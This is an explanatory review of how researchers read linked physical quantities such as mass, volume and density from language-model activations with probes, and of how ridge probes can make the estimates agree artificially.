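# Consistency of linked physical quantities in the internal representations of language models

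## What are linked quantities, and how are they read from a language model?

Linked quantities are quantities whose values constrain one another. For example, an object's mass and volume determine its density, and a train's positions at noon and at one o'clock determine its average velocity between those times. Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, hold a fair amount of numerical information. Researchers have used the numbers that a model computes while it processes a name to estimate where a city is, how many people live there and when a person was born. Most of that research compares each estimate with the true value. When quantities are linked, the estimates can also be compared with one another. If a model's internal value for a ball's density does not equal its value for the mass divided by its value for the volume, at least one of the three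 is wrong, and researchers can detect this without knowing the true values.

*Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) defines a quantity as a number together with a unit, and a numeric property as anything that a quantity naturally describes, such as a birth year or a latitude. Units matter especially when several quantities have to be consistent. Even accurate estimates of a mass in kilograms and a volume in litres will not give the right number for a density in pounds per cubic foot unless the units are converted.

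### What a language model computes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "The bowling ball weighs seven", a good model assigns most of the probability to units of weight and almost none to unrelated words.

Most of today's chatbots run on a type of network called a transformer. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a transformer as a long series of additions. The model first looks up a vector, an ordered list of numbers, for each token. Every layer then adds two updates to that vector. An attention block brings in information from the token's own position and earlier ones, and a feedforward block transforms the result at each position separately. After the last layer,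 the model uses the vector at the final position to compute a score for each token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. It draws a token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

An activation is the vector at one layer for one token. In Llama 2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023 and that is common in this research because anyone can download it, an activation has 4,096 numbers in the smallest model and 8,192 in the largest. None of these numbers is labeled "weight" or "latitude". If the information is there, it is probably spread across many of them. For a name such as "bowling ball", researchers usually take the activation at the last token. Attention uses only the text up to the current token, so the activation at "bowling" cannot reflect whether the next word is "ball" or "alley".

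### How a probe reads a quantity

A probe is a small predictor that reads a quantity from activations while the model itself stays fixed. Suppose the quantity is weight. A researcher compiles a list of objects with known weights, runs each name through the model and saves the activations. She sets some of the objects aside and fits the probe to the rest. A linear probe, which is the usual choice, multiplies each number in the activation by a coefficient and adds up the results:

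ŷ = b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

The a's are the numbers in the activation, b and the w's are the fitted coefficients, and ŷ is the internal estimate. This estimate may differ from the weight the model would state if asked. Studies also differ in what they train the probe to predict. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, trained their probes on true coordinates and dates. Heinzerling and Inui instead asked the model for each value and trained their probes on its answers, so a good score means the activations predict what the model will say, whether or not it is correct.

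Fitting such a formula is almost too easy. The activations of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 contain 5,120 numbers, and Heinzerling and Inui had 1,000 entities per property. With more coefficients than examples, a linear formula can generally reproduce any set of training values, including random ones. Gurnee and Tegmark guarded against this with ridge regression, which minimises the squared errors plus a penalty on large coefficients:

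Σ(y − ŷ)² + λΣw²

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Heinzerling and Inui used partial least squares, which first reduces the activation to a few directions that vary together with the target. Both methods are judged by their score on held-out items, which were not used in the fitting.

The usual score is R², the share of a quantity's variance that the predictions explain:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

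where ȳ is the mean of the true values. Take four held-out objects that weigh 1, 2, 3 and 6 kg. Their mean is 3, and their squared distances from it add up to 14. If the probe predicts 1, 3, 3 and 5 kg, its squared errors add up to 2, and R² is 1 − 2/14, or about 0.86. A perfect probe gets 1. A probe that answers "3 kg" every time gets 0, and one that does worse than that gets a negative score. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, Heinzerling and Inui report 0.91 for birth years but only 0.43 for the elevation of places.

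The denominator makes R² depend on the test set as well as on the probe. Errors of the same size on four objects of 2, 3, 3 and 4 kg would give an R² of 0. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that the score has no fixed meaning without two reference points. The floor is what some simple part of the input predicts, and the ceiling is the best that anyone could do from the whole input. In one of Garg's experiments, a probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40 when the data changed, yet the probe still covered about four fifths of the distance between floor and ceiling. The score fell because the data had become less informative, although the raw score alone made the model look worse.

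Many studies also report a rank correlation, which measures only how well the probe orders the items. This is often enough for a single quantity, but it may not be for linked quantities, because dividing a mass rank by a volume rank does not give a density.

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews two older worries about probes. The first is that a probe may score well by memorising its training data. A common control is to shuffle the labels and fit the probe again. If it does nearly as well, the original score is little evidence about the model. Linear probes tend to pass this test better than more flexible ones, which is a good part of their appeal. The second worry, which is harder to address, is that a quantity can be present in the activations without affecting the model's answer. The researcher fits the probe after the model's training has ended, and nothing in the procedure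 shows that the model's later layers use what the probe found.

### Four kinds of link

The strictest links come from definitions. Density is mass divided by volume, and average velocity is change of position divided by time. With estimates of all three quantities in a definition, a researcher can do the division and see whether the numbers match. The check is exact if the three estimates concern the same thing, but it is easy to mix up a hollow object with its material. A beach ball as a whole has a very low density, while its plastic skin is about as dense as water, and a probe trained on the densities of materials would give the density of the plastic. *Smaller = Denser, and the Brain Knows It* (Peters, Balzer and Shams, 2015), a study of everyday objects and what people expect them to weigh, describes a related mistake. Density strictly involves mass, but people ordinarily use weight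 instead, as the researchers did in their own measurements.

Physical laws link quantities that have separate definitions. The gravitational force between two bodies is inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them, so doubling the distance reduces the force to a quarter. Where the law holds, this ratio gives an exact check on a model's estimates, and the researcher does not need to know the masses. Other laws come with more conditions. The rule that falling objects gain speed at the same rate ignores air resistance, so a model's estimates for a feather may be correct even if they break the rule.

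Geometry supplies a third kind of link, which can also be checked exactly. The coordinates of two cities determine the distance between them, so a separate estimate of that distance can be compared with the coordinates. Distances constrain each other even without coordinates. For example, three towns in a flat landscape cannot lie 3, 4 and 8 km apart, because the 7 km route through the third town would be shorter than the 8 km direct line.

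The last kind of link is looser. Larger objects tend to be heavier, but no law requires a given large object to outweigh a given small one. *Weight illusions explained by efficient coding based on correlated natural statistics* gives a correlation of 0.67 between mass and volume, both on logarithmic scales, for a large sample of everyday objects that a person can lift. Volume therefore accounts for about 45% of the variation in log mass (0.67 squared). Because the link is only a tendency, the estimates for a single object can't show whether a model respects it. The only sensible check is whether the estimates for many objects show about the same correlation as the objects themselves.

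Even then, the choice of objects matters. Peters and colleagues collected volumes and weights for 195 man-made objects that people lift, such as mugs, staplers, shoes and phones. They found that the smaller ones are typically denser, with a correlation of −0.57 between the logarithms of volume and density. They found no such relation in a set of 28 natural objects, such as fruit and pinecones, or in a set of man-made objects too big to lift. A model could therefore look inconsistent just because someone compared its estimates for furniture with a relation that holds for man-made objects people can lift.

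### A beach ball and a bowling ball

A bowling ball is roughly 22 cm across and can weigh 7 kg. A beach ball might be 40 cm across and weigh 100 g. A probe could read both sizes accurately from a model's activations even if the model estimated weight from size alone, at about half a kilogram per litre. The model's weight estimates would then be about 2.8 kg for the bowling ball and 17 kg for the beach ball, both far from the true values.

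The weight probe could still score fairly well. By the arithmetic above, a good rule for predicting weight from size would reach an R² of about 0.45 (on the logarithmic scale) on everyday objects. It would probably do much better on a list that runs from thimbles to lorries, because volume varies far more than density across such a list. Someone who saw only the size and weight scores might well conclude that the model represents both quantities.

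Reading the linked quantities together makes the fault much easier to see. The beach ball has a volume of about 33 litres, so a weight of 17 kg implies a density of roughly 500 grams per litre. If a density probe gives a value close to the true one, about 3 grams per litre, the three estimates cannot describe the same object. The check would miss the fault if the density estimate came from the same crude rule, because all three numbers would then agree perfectly even though two of them were wrong. Agreement is therefore informative about a model's picture of the world only when considered together with accuracy, and preferably on objects like these two, which don't follow the usual pattern.

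Evidence from word embeddings supports the worry about shortcuts. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated part of Gurnee and Tegmark's study with static word embeddings in place of a language model. A static word embedding gives each word one fixed vector, whatever the context, which an algorithm learns from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Linear probes on these vectors predicted the coordinates of places with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 and the years in which historical figures died with an R² of 0.42 to 0.57. Llama 2 does much better on the places, at 0.88 to 0.91, so the embeddings do not account for its whole result. But they show that a probe can predict these quantities moderately well from word association alone, and "beach ball" surely appears near "inflatable" often enough for something similar to happen with weight.

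A system can get individual quantities about right and still get the relations between them wrong, as human vision shows. Smeets and Brenner (2023), in *The cost of aiming for the best answers*, collect many cases in which people perceive related attributes with values that cannot all be true. For example, after someone looks at a waterfall for a long time, the rock beside it seems to drift upwards, sometimes for tens of seconds, without ever seeming to get any higher. The perceived velocity contradicts the perceived position, since velocity is the rate of change of position. Smeets and Brenner think perception estimates each attribute separately, from separate evidence, without maintaining a single consistent picture. Whether something similar happens in language models is an empirical question that accurate probes for single quantities don't settle.

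A world model is an internal representation that captures the state and structure of whatever the data describe. Researchers disagree about how coherent the representation must be, and how much the network must use it, to count as a world model. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) requires at least a simple map, such as a linear probe, from the network's internal state to a simplified description of the world.

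Researchers have tested single quantities much more often than they have directly tested whether linked quantities agree. Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025) ran one of the few direct tests in *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*. They observe that conventional probing examines one attribute at a time and can pick up other attributes along with it. They applied each probe to several attributes of the same people and places, and compared the resulting correlations with those in the real data. Most other studies set out to measure something else, so any evidence they provide about consistency is incidental.

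## How can the agreement of two internal estimates be measured?

Where a definition links the quantities, a researcher can measure how far the estimates break it. Mass is density times volume, so the check for one object is a subtraction of logarithms:

residual = log mass − log density − log volume

The consistency residual is the logarithm of the mass estimate minus the logarithms of the density and volume estimates. It is zero when the three internal estimates fit together. Because the residual is logarithmic, a given value means the same proportional mismatch for a thimble as for a lorry. In base 10, a residual of 0.3 means that the mass estimate is twice what the density and volume estimates imply. If a model's estimates for a beach ball are a mass of 17 kg, a volume of 33 litres and a density of 3 grams per litre, then density times volume is about 100 grams. The mass estimate is roughly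 170 times as large, so the residual is about 2.2.

It helps to look separately at the average residual over many objects and the spread around that average. Training the density probe on pounds per cubic foot and forgetting to convert, for example, would shift every residual by the same amount without changing the spread. The spread is usually more interesting because it reflects how much the disagreement between the estimates varies from object to object.

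### How small a residual counts as agreement?

Suppose that the mass, density and volume probes each make errors with a standard deviation of 0.3 in log10, which is a factor of 2, and that the errors are independent. The true values satisfy the definition exactly, so they cancel out and leave only the errors:

residual = error in log mass − error in log density − error in log volume

The variances of independent errors add up even when the errors are subtracted, so the residual has a standard deviation of √(3 × 0.3²), or 0.52, which is a factor of 3.3. A spread of 0.52 would reveal nothing beyond the accuracy of the three probes. Only a smaller spread shows that the errors agree, meaning that when the mass estimate for an object is too high, its density or volume estimate tends to be too high as well. The spread can also exceed 0.52, for instance if the density and volume errors are positively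 correlated with each other but not with the mass errors.

Real probes rarely have equal errors, but the baseline is easy to compute from their actual errors. The researcher repeatedly combines the mass error of one object with the density error of a second and the volume error of a third, then measures the spread of the resulting residuals. The factor of 2 above is only for illustration. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) reports reading the size of written numerals from the activations of Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, with a median error of 2.3% in simple artificial prompts and 19% in scientific papers. The weight of an object that the text only names is presumably harder to read than a number written in the text.

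### How errors grow in a calculation

Deriving one quantity from others can greatly magnify errors. Suppose a probe reads a runner's position with an error of 0.5 m at two moments 0.1 s apart. If the two errors are independent, their difference has a typical size of √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.7 m. Dividing by 0.1 s gives a velocity error of about 7 m/s, as fast as many people can sprint. The estimate from a separate velocity probe accurate to 1 m/s would usually differ greatly from the derived velocity, but this would not be evidence that the model is inconsistent. Reading the positions one second apart would cut the error to 0.7 m/s, although the result would be an average over that second. An error shared by both positions cancels, so if the probe places the runner half a metre too far east both times, the derived velocity is still correct.

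Powers also enlarge errors. In an inverse-square law, a distance estimate that is 5% too long gives a force about 9% too weak, and one that is 5% too short gives a force about 11% too strong. For small errors, the percentage error in the result is roughly the original percentage error times the exponent, or 10% here. A volume calculated from a diameter therefore has about three times the diameter's percentage error.

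*Multi-output Gaussian process prediction of physical fields under linear equality constraints* (2026) describes the same problem in models that predict several physical quantities at once. If a model calculates one quantity from the others using a constraint, that quantity's error accumulates all of theirs. The choice of which quantity to derive is arbitrary, but it can change the accuracy substantially. The logarithmic residual avoids this choice because it has the same size whichever of the three quantities the researcher solves for. In ordinary units, the size depends on the choice. For example, the runner's mismatch is a number ten times larger in metres per second than in metres. Dividing the residual by the spread predicted from the probes' errors removes this difference.

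### Agreement that the probes create

Three useless probes can have a residual of zero. Suppose each one ignores the activations and predicts the average of its training values for every object. The average log mass equals the average log density plus the average log volume, because log mass equals log density plus log volume for each object. The residual is therefore zero, and so is each probe's R².

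Ridge regression, the method that Gurnee and Tegmark used for places and dates, has this property too, and its R² can be high, which makes the problem much harder to notice. Let each row of a matrix A hold the activation of one training object, and let y be the list of their log masses. Leaving out the constant b for simplicity, the coefficients that minimise the ridge formula are

w = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹Aᵀy

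where Aᵀ is A with rows and columns swapped and I is the identity matrix. For a new object with activation a, the estimate is

ŷ = aᵀ(AᵀA + λI)⁻¹Aᵀy = h₁y₁ + h₂y₂ + … + hₙyₙ

The estimate is a weighted sum of the training values y. The weights h depend on the activations and on λ, but not on y. If a researcher fits the mass, density and volume probes on the same activations with the same λ, all three use the same weights, so any linear relation among the training values also holds among the estimates.

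Suppose there are only three training objects, and the new object's activation gives them weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Training object | Weight h | Log mass (g) | Log volume (cm³) | Log density (g/cm³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling ball | 0.5 | 3.85 | 3.75 | 0.10 |
| Beach ball | 0.3 | 2.00 | 4.53 | −2.53 |
| Golf ball | 0.2 | 1.66 | 1.61 | 0.05 |
| Estimate for the new object | | 2.86 | 3.56 | −0.70 |

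The estimates are about 720 grams, 3.6 litres and 0.2 grams per cubic centimetre, and they agree perfectly, since the mass divided by the volume gives the density. They would agree even if they were wrong for the new object. They are roughly right for a basketball and far too high for a feather, and the input could even be a list of random numbers instead of an activation. Real fits use hundreds of objects and some of the weights are negative, but the same arithmetic holds.

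Statisticians have known this for a long time, and in other fields it is useful. Salzmann and Urtasun (2010), in *Implicitly Constrained Gaussian Process Regression for Monocular Non-Rigid Pose Estimation*, showed that the average prediction of a Gaussian process, a more general method that includes ridge regression as a special case, satisfies any linear constraint that its training examples satisfy. They wanted physically possible predictions because they were recovering three-dimensional poses from single images. *Machine Learning Conservation Laws of Dynamical systems* (2024) also uses the predictions' linear dependence on the training values, in this case to solve for unknown values. When testing a language model, however, a zero residual may reflect only the constraint in the training values, not anything about the model.

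The problem also affects quantities other than density. Velocity is a linear function of two positions when the time between them is fixed, and an inverse-square law becomes linear in logarithms. Training the probes on the model's stated answers, as Heinzerling and Inui did, changes the result but doesn't solve the problem, because the answers for mass, density and volume may well contradict one another. If they do, then by the same algebra the residual for a new object is a weighted sum of the contradictions in the training answers. The probes then mostly reproduce an inconsistency that the researcher could have found by asking the model.

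### Designs that avoid the problem

Partial least squares (PLS), the method Heinzerling and Inui used, does not satisfy linear relations automatically. Its directions depend on the target, so a mass probe and a density probe tend to use different directions and give the training objects different weights. However, a single PLS model fitted to all three targets at once uses the same directions for each, which makes the relation hold automatically. The relation also comes closer to holding automatically as PLS keeps more directions, because PLS then approaches ordinary least squares, which is ridge regression with λ set to zero. Heinzerling and Inui needed only two to six directions to reach 95% of their best R², and Takagi and colleagues fitted a separate PLS probe for each attribute, so the relation probably does not hold automatically for their probes.

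A more thorough solution is to read the quantities from different activations. A researcher can ask about an object's mass, density and volume in separate prompts and fit each probe at the end of its own prompt. For a moving body, the researcher can read the positions and the velocity at different time steps. Reading from different layers also works in principle but may give less independence than expected. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that number probes fitted at one layer generalise strongly to the others, which suggests that the layers hold much the same information in much the same form.

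Training each probe on different objects is a weaker safeguard. The estimates no longer have to add up exactly, but with enough objects they will nearly do so, because each ridge probe approaches the best linear prediction from the activations, and the best linear prediction of a sum is the sum of the best linear predictions. Nonlinear links don't have this problem. If the probes predict mass, density and volume rather than their logarithms, ridge regression doesn't force the mass estimate to equal the product of the other two. Nor does it force a distance estimate to match the distance calculated from the estimated coordinates.

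Yuchi and colleagues give a good example of a linear link that avoids the problem, although they were studying something else. They asked seven open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. Ridge probes read log a and log b at the end of each numeral, and another ridge probe read log(a/b) at the end of the prompt. By definition, log(a/b) is log a minus log b, but the probes used activations at different tokens, so nothing forced the estimates to agree. Comparing the separate estimates of a and b became less reliable when the numbers were within a factor of 2 of each other, and was no better than chance when they were within about 15%. The direct estimate of the ratio was more accurate at every distance between the numbers, in every model. Yuchi and colleagues compared only accuracy, so the size of the residual is unknown, but the two estimates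 of the ratio can't be identical.

The shuffled-label control works for any of these designs, as long as the shuffle moves each object's mass, density and volume together to another object's activation. Any agreement between errors that remains after shuffling must come from the fitting procedure, and with ridge probes on shared activations, all of the agreement will remain. Heinzerling and Inui used shuffled labels and random activations to check their R² scores, and the same runs would also work for checking a residual.

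### Loose links and partial correlation

For loose links, such as the one between size and weight, a correlation has to take the place of the residual. But a probe for one quantity can correlate with another simply because the two go together in the world. Large places tend to have more people, for example, and a perfect area probe would show some correlation with population. Partial correlation removes this part:

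r(x, y | z) = (r(x, y) − r(x, z) r(y, z)) / √((1 − r(x, z)²)(1 − r(y, z)²))

Partial correlation is the correlation between x and y with z held fixed. Takagi and colleagues compute it on ranks rather than raw values to get two measures. Fidelity is the partial correlation between a probe's estimates and the quantity it is meant to estimate, with the other quantity held fixed. Contamination is the partial correlation between the probe's estimates and the other quantity, with the probe's target quantity held fixed.

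Suppose an area probe correlates at 0.8 with true area and at 0.6 with true population. Area and population correlate at 0.57 in the 9,722 places for which Takagi and colleagues collected both. Fidelity is then (0.8 − 0.6 × 0.57) / √((1 − 0.6²)(1 − 0.57²)), or about 0.70. Contamination, by the same formula with the roles swapped, is about 0.29. The correlation between area and population therefore explains much of the 0.6, but the probe also picks up some population information that area can't explain. In their own measurements of contamination, Takagi and colleagues run the area probe on prompts that ask about population, which is a harder test of whether the two quantities share directions in the activations. They found some probes with high fidelity and low contamination, and others with the reverse.

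The method works poorly when two quantities are very highly correlated. Birth year and the year a person started working correlate at 0.98 in the same data. A birth-year probe that correlated at 0.90 with both would have a fidelity of 0.21. If its correlation with the start of work were 0.88 instead, its fidelity would be 0.40. A difference of 0.02, which could easily be noise, nearly doubles the result. Takagi and colleagues also note that they can hold only one other quantity fixed at a time, so they would not detect an area probe that tracked, say, wealth.

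Work on arithmetic suggests that contamination is common. In computing 23 × 17 by hand, the first step, 3 × 7 = 21, gives both the last digit of the answer and the 2 to carry, so a probe for the carry can succeed by reading the 21. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) looked for the geometric pattern that each quantity forms in the activations of three models, then removed the directions of related quantities and fitted the patterns again. It classed the pattern as inherited from a related quantity in 81% of 1,330 cases. The rule is strict, since a pattern counts as the quantity's own only if the evidence for it becomes stronger after the removal, and some inheritance is inevitable when one quantity is a function of another. Still, between 78% and 91% of pairs of quantities had directions that overlapped more than expected by chance, and this figure does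 not depend on the rule.

### Too little agreement and too much

A model's estimates of size and weight can agree too little or too much. Their correlation will be weaker than the correlation between the real sizes and weights if the model stores the two separately and roughly, and stronger if it estimates weight partly from size. For everyday objects that a person can lift, the real correlation between mass and volume was 0.67, so a correlation of 0.9 between the estimates would suggest that the model is estimating weight partly from size.

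The two failures can cancel. Suppose a model's size and weight estimates actually correlate at 0.9, but probe noise makes up a quarter of the variance in each measured estimate. The noise lowers the observed correlation to 0.9 × 0.75, or about 0.68, and the model looks almost perfectly calibrated.

Atypical objects such as the beach ball distinguish the two failures, because their weight is far from what one would guess from their size. A researcher can calculate how much heavier or lighter each object is than expected from its volume, do the same with the internal estimates, and plot the estimated deviations against the true ones. If the internal estimates capture the exceptions, the points should follow a line with a slope near 1. If the weight estimates merely follow size, the slope will be near 0. Random noise scatters the points around the line but does not flatten it, so the slope is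 more useful here than a correlation. However, ridge regression pulls estimates towards the average, so the slope would probably be somewhat below 1 even for a good model. The same plot for static word embeddings would show how much of the slope word association alone can produce.

### How models space numbers

A residual also depends on the scale of the estimates, and there is good evidence that language models do not space numbers evenly. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) took numbers from groups around successive powers of ten, such as 81 to 120 and 981 to 1,020. They put each number in a prompt that repeats numbers and recorded the activation at the final equals sign. They then placed every number on a line using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the activations vary most without using the numbers themselves.

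Their main measure, β, describes how the gaps between groups change from one power of ten to the next. On an ordinary number line, each gap is ten times the previous one, so β is 10. On a logarithmic line, the gaps are equal, so β is 1. A value below 1 means even stronger compression. In the five models that kept the numbers in roughly the right order, β ranged from 0.54 to 1.33. The sixth, Llama 3.1 8B, had a rank correlation of only 0.41 with the true order, so its β of 1.14 means little.

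With PLS trained on the numbers, β was higher in every model, at 2.6 for the smallest Llama 2 and about 15 (with a large uncertainty) for Mistral-7B. AlQuabeh and colleagues conclude that PLS stretches the line to fit the target and hides the compression. As a control, they used random letter strings, with longer strings standing in for larger numbers. In Pythia-2.8B, the strings had almost the same β as the numbers (0.53 and 0.54) and were nearly as well ordered, so part of the pattern in that model may come from the length of the text. The evidence is clearer for Llama 2 and GPT-2 Large, where the strings were badly out of order.

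Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, measured distances between whole activations, which avoids having to choose a line. For numbers, durations and lengths, in 16 layers of two models, differences between logarithms always predicted these distances better than plain differences did. Cacioli explains that linear probes still work well on plain numbers because a logarithmic curve is nearly straight over a short range. Models probably compress large numbers because small numbers are much more common in text, so telling small ones apart is more useful. But here too, the results depend on the method of analysis. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, examined single neurons in 17 models. When they selected neurons by linear correlation with the number, they found only neurons whose activity steadily rises or falls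 as the number increases. With a more flexible criterion, they also found neurons in every model that respond most to a number in the middle of the range.

This evidence favours a logarithmic scale for masses and volumes. Training a probe on plain kilograms would mainly reduce its errors on the heaviest objects, and an error of 1 kg would count the same for a mug as for a lorry. Coordinates and velocities have to stay on an ordinary scale because they can be negative, and negative numbers have no real logarithm. However, the evidence comes mostly from numerals in the prompt and may not carry over to facts that a model has to recall. When AlQuabeh and colleagues asked two Llama models for the populations of places, the ordering was too poor for β to be reliable. The choice of unit may also matter, because Cacioli found that different amounts in the same unit had more similar activations than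 equal amounts in different units, such as 120 seconds and 2 minutes. A probe trained on one unit might therefore do badly on another, in which case the residual would reflect the wording of the prompts.

Logarithms have a drawback, because they also make the density relation linear. If a researcher chooses them based on the evidence on spacing and then fits three ridge probes to the same activations, the residual will be zero for any model.

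## Do estimates of everyday objects' size, weight and speed fit together?

Researchers treated the physical properties of everyday objects as linked before today's language models existed. People rarely write that a house is bigger than a person, because everyone knows it, but they do write that someone entered a house, which implies it. Forbes and Choi (2017), in *VERB PHYSICS*, used such clues to infer which of two objects is bigger, heavier, stronger, more rigid or faster.

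### Passing evidence from weight to size

The system is a network of linked guesses, such as whether a person is bigger than a basketball and whether throwers are generally bigger than the things they throw. Each guess is a set of probabilities for three answers: more, less or about the same. If "person threw basketball" appears often enough in a large body of text, a link pulls these two guesses towards the same answer. Links also connect similar objects and similar verbs. The most relevant links join two properties of the same verb, so evidence that throwers are heavier than what they throw also counts as evidence that they are bigger.

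An algorithm called belief propagation sends messages along the links. For a link from weight to size, the message is

message(s) = Σ ψ(w, s) p(w)

where w is an answer about weight, p(w) is its current probability, s is an answer about size, and the sum runs over the three possible values of w. The score ψ is 0.7 when the two answers match and between 0.1 and 0.2 when they differ. Suppose the system gives an 80% probability to the thrower being heavier and 10% to each of the other answers. The message in favour of "bigger" is then 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 0.6. If the size guess on its own had been 40% for "bigger", 10% for "about the same" and 50% for "smaller", multiplying by the message and rescaling would raise "bigger" to 63%.

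The links between properties join only verbs, so evidence about two objects' weights can affect the estimate of their relative sizes only through a verb such as "throw". For example, a person outweighs a basketball, so throwers probably outweigh what they throw. Throwers are then probably bigger than what they throw, so a person is probably bigger than a basketball.

The network improved accuracy, but there is no sign that the links between properties were the reason. With labels for 5% of the verb patterns and 20% of the object pairs, it was 75% accurate at predicting what other verb patterns imply, compared with 66% for a classifier that used only static word embeddings. In the reverse task, predicting comparisons between objects, it was 70% accurate, compared with 66% for the classifier. Forbes and Choi also tested how individual kinds of link affected predictions about the size of objects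 in verb patterns. Their best network for that task had no links between properties and scored 71%. Adding them lowered the score to 62%, the same as the word embeddings alone. This was one test on one property, so the links may help elsewhere. But they only push two properties towards the same answer. That is right for a person and a basketball, because the person is both larger and heavier, but wrong for a beach ball and a bowling ball, because the beach ball is larger but lighter.

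The method worked poorly for speed. For verbs, the network scored 87%, slightly below the 88% from always giving the most common answer. For objects, it scored 61%, slightly below the 63% from word embeddings. An object keeps its size and weight, but its speed depends on what is happening to it. A thrown ball, for example, is faster than the person who threw it for only a few seconds. Later work on everyday objects has mostly left speed out.

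### Separate probes for mass and length

In *Do Language Embeddings Capture Scales?*, Zhang, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020) tried to predict amounts instead of comparisons. They fitted linear probes for mass, length and price to two early language models, BERT and ELMo, and to word2vec, a set of static word embeddings. Their reference values were measurements that people had mentioned alongside nouns on the web. They divided each scale into 12 logarithmic buckets, each covering a factor of ten, and trained the probes to predict how an object's values were distributed across the buckets. They predicted a distribution rather than a single value because a word like "crane" can mean a bird or a machine.

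| Quantity | Same guess for every object | word2vec | ELMo | BERT | Random draw from the object's own values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 15% | 26% | 36% | 33% | 54% |
| Length | 24% | 30% | 43% | 42% | 57% |
| Price | 24% | 26% | 37% | 33% | 48% |

The percentages show how often the most probable bucket was right. Zhang and colleagues treat the last column as a loose upper bound. ELMo's accuracy was a little over halfway from the first column to the last for all three quantities. Word2vec's was 28% of the way for mass and only 8% for price.

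The buckets are wide: the one around 10 kg runs from about 3 to 32 kg, so it includes both a bowling ball and most medium-sized dogs. Even so, a probe that estimated a beach ball's mass at 17 kg instead of 100 g would be off by two buckets.

Zhang and colleagues never compared the mass and length estimates for the same object. They fitted a separate probe to each quantity and scored it on its own list, with about 76,000 masses and 245,000 lengths. Their design would have suited a comparison in one respect, because the mass probe used the activations for "The X is heavy" and the length probe used those for "The X is big", so the fitting would not have forced the two estimates to agree. However, the lengths would have been a poor guide to volume. They mix widths with heights, and the values for "runner" include both the lengths of strips of cloth and the distances of races.

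They also used their probes to answer the comparisons from Verb Physics. Word2vec got 74% right and BERT 71%. A version of BERT that they retrained with all numbers in scientific notation got 76%, and using the web measurements directly got 77%. So word2vec's word associations were about as good as the language models for deciding which of two objects has more of something, although the language models were better at predicting amounts.

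### When the larger object is lighter

An undergraduate thesis at Emory University, *What Transformers Might Know About the Physical World* (Shi, 2021), seems to be the first study to compare a language model's judgments of size and weight. It examined T5, a Google model trained by filling gaps in text. Shi considered three possibilities: T5 might have learned size and weight as separate properties, much as people do; it might have learned neither; or it might have learned some properties better than others and use those to judge the rest. Correct answers about a plate and an acorn can't distinguish the first possibility from the third, because a plate is both larger and heavier, so a model that merely ranked plates above acorns would get both questions right.

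Shi gave T5 a sentence with a gap, such as "A cat is ___ than a bear", and recorded the model's loss on the word "smaller" rather than using probes. The loss is low when the model gives the word a high probability. Shi counted a comparison as correct if the loss was lower than with the two animals swapped. Most tests began with a few introductory sentences, saying for example that animals live outside and differ in size.

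The first four experiments used animals. For size and weight, Shi took 15 species, from mosquito to elephant, which make 105 pairs. The 11-billion-parameter version of T5 did far better than chance on both properties, while the smallest version, with 60 million parameters, was at chance. For shape and colour, Shi grouped 30 species by T5's losses on various adjectives and compared the results with groups made by people. The overlap was 70% for shape and 60% for colour, compared with about 40% by chance.

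Testing T5 on animals could not show whether it separates size from weight, because larger animals are usually heavier. Shi also used the size order as the correct order for weight, which places bears above cows, although an ordinary dairy cow outweighs most bears.

To address this problem, Shi's fifth experiment used 15 pairs in which the larger object is the lighter one, such as a beach ball and a bowling ball, a balloon and a brick, or a parachute and a motorcycle. Each pair had two wordings per property, giving 30 comparisons for size and 30 for weight. T5 did much better than chance on weight and worse than chance on size. The p-values in the thesis correspond to 27 correct answers out of 30 for weight and 8 out of 30 for size. Shi concluded that T5 had learned weight better than size and probably bases its answers about size on weight. Shi's explanation is that weight matters more for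 power and stability and also changes less easily, since squeezing a sponge makes it smaller but not lighter.

The result for weight is fairly convincing. T5 gave the right answer even when the heavier object was the smaller one, so it wasn't estimating weight from size. The conclusion about size is much weaker. Two wordings of the same question are not independent, and if each pair counts only once, a result as extreme as 4 correct out of 15 would occur about 12% of the time by chance. The choice of objects may also have caused some of the errors, because most of the larger objects are thin sheets, such as a leaf, a flag or a napkin. A sheet of paper covers more area than a knife but has less volume, so it's not obvious that the paper is larger.

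The animal results don't fit the conclusion well either. Judging from the p-values, the largest T5 seems to have been right on about 95% of the size comparisons but only about three quarters of the weight comparisons. If weight were generally learned better than size, T5 should have scored higher on weight. A single rough scale of "more", on which solid and heavy things rank high, would explain the 15 pairs about as well as Shi's account does. A correlation between T5's size and weight judgments might have helped decide between the two explanations, but Shi did not calculate one. The losses describe the model's output, so they give little evidence about how T5 stores either property.

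### Size comparisons in the first chatbots

*POSQA* (Shu, Han and colleagues, 2023) tested only size, with 12,000 questions about 92 things ranging from a proton to the universe. GPT-3 did barely better than chance on yes-or-no questions, such as whether one thing is bigger than another, getting 52% right. It got 69% right when asked which of two things is bigger or smaller. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, scored 69% and 73% on these two kinds of question. On a sample of 100 questions, ChatGPT got 77% right, and people who could not look anything up got 88%.

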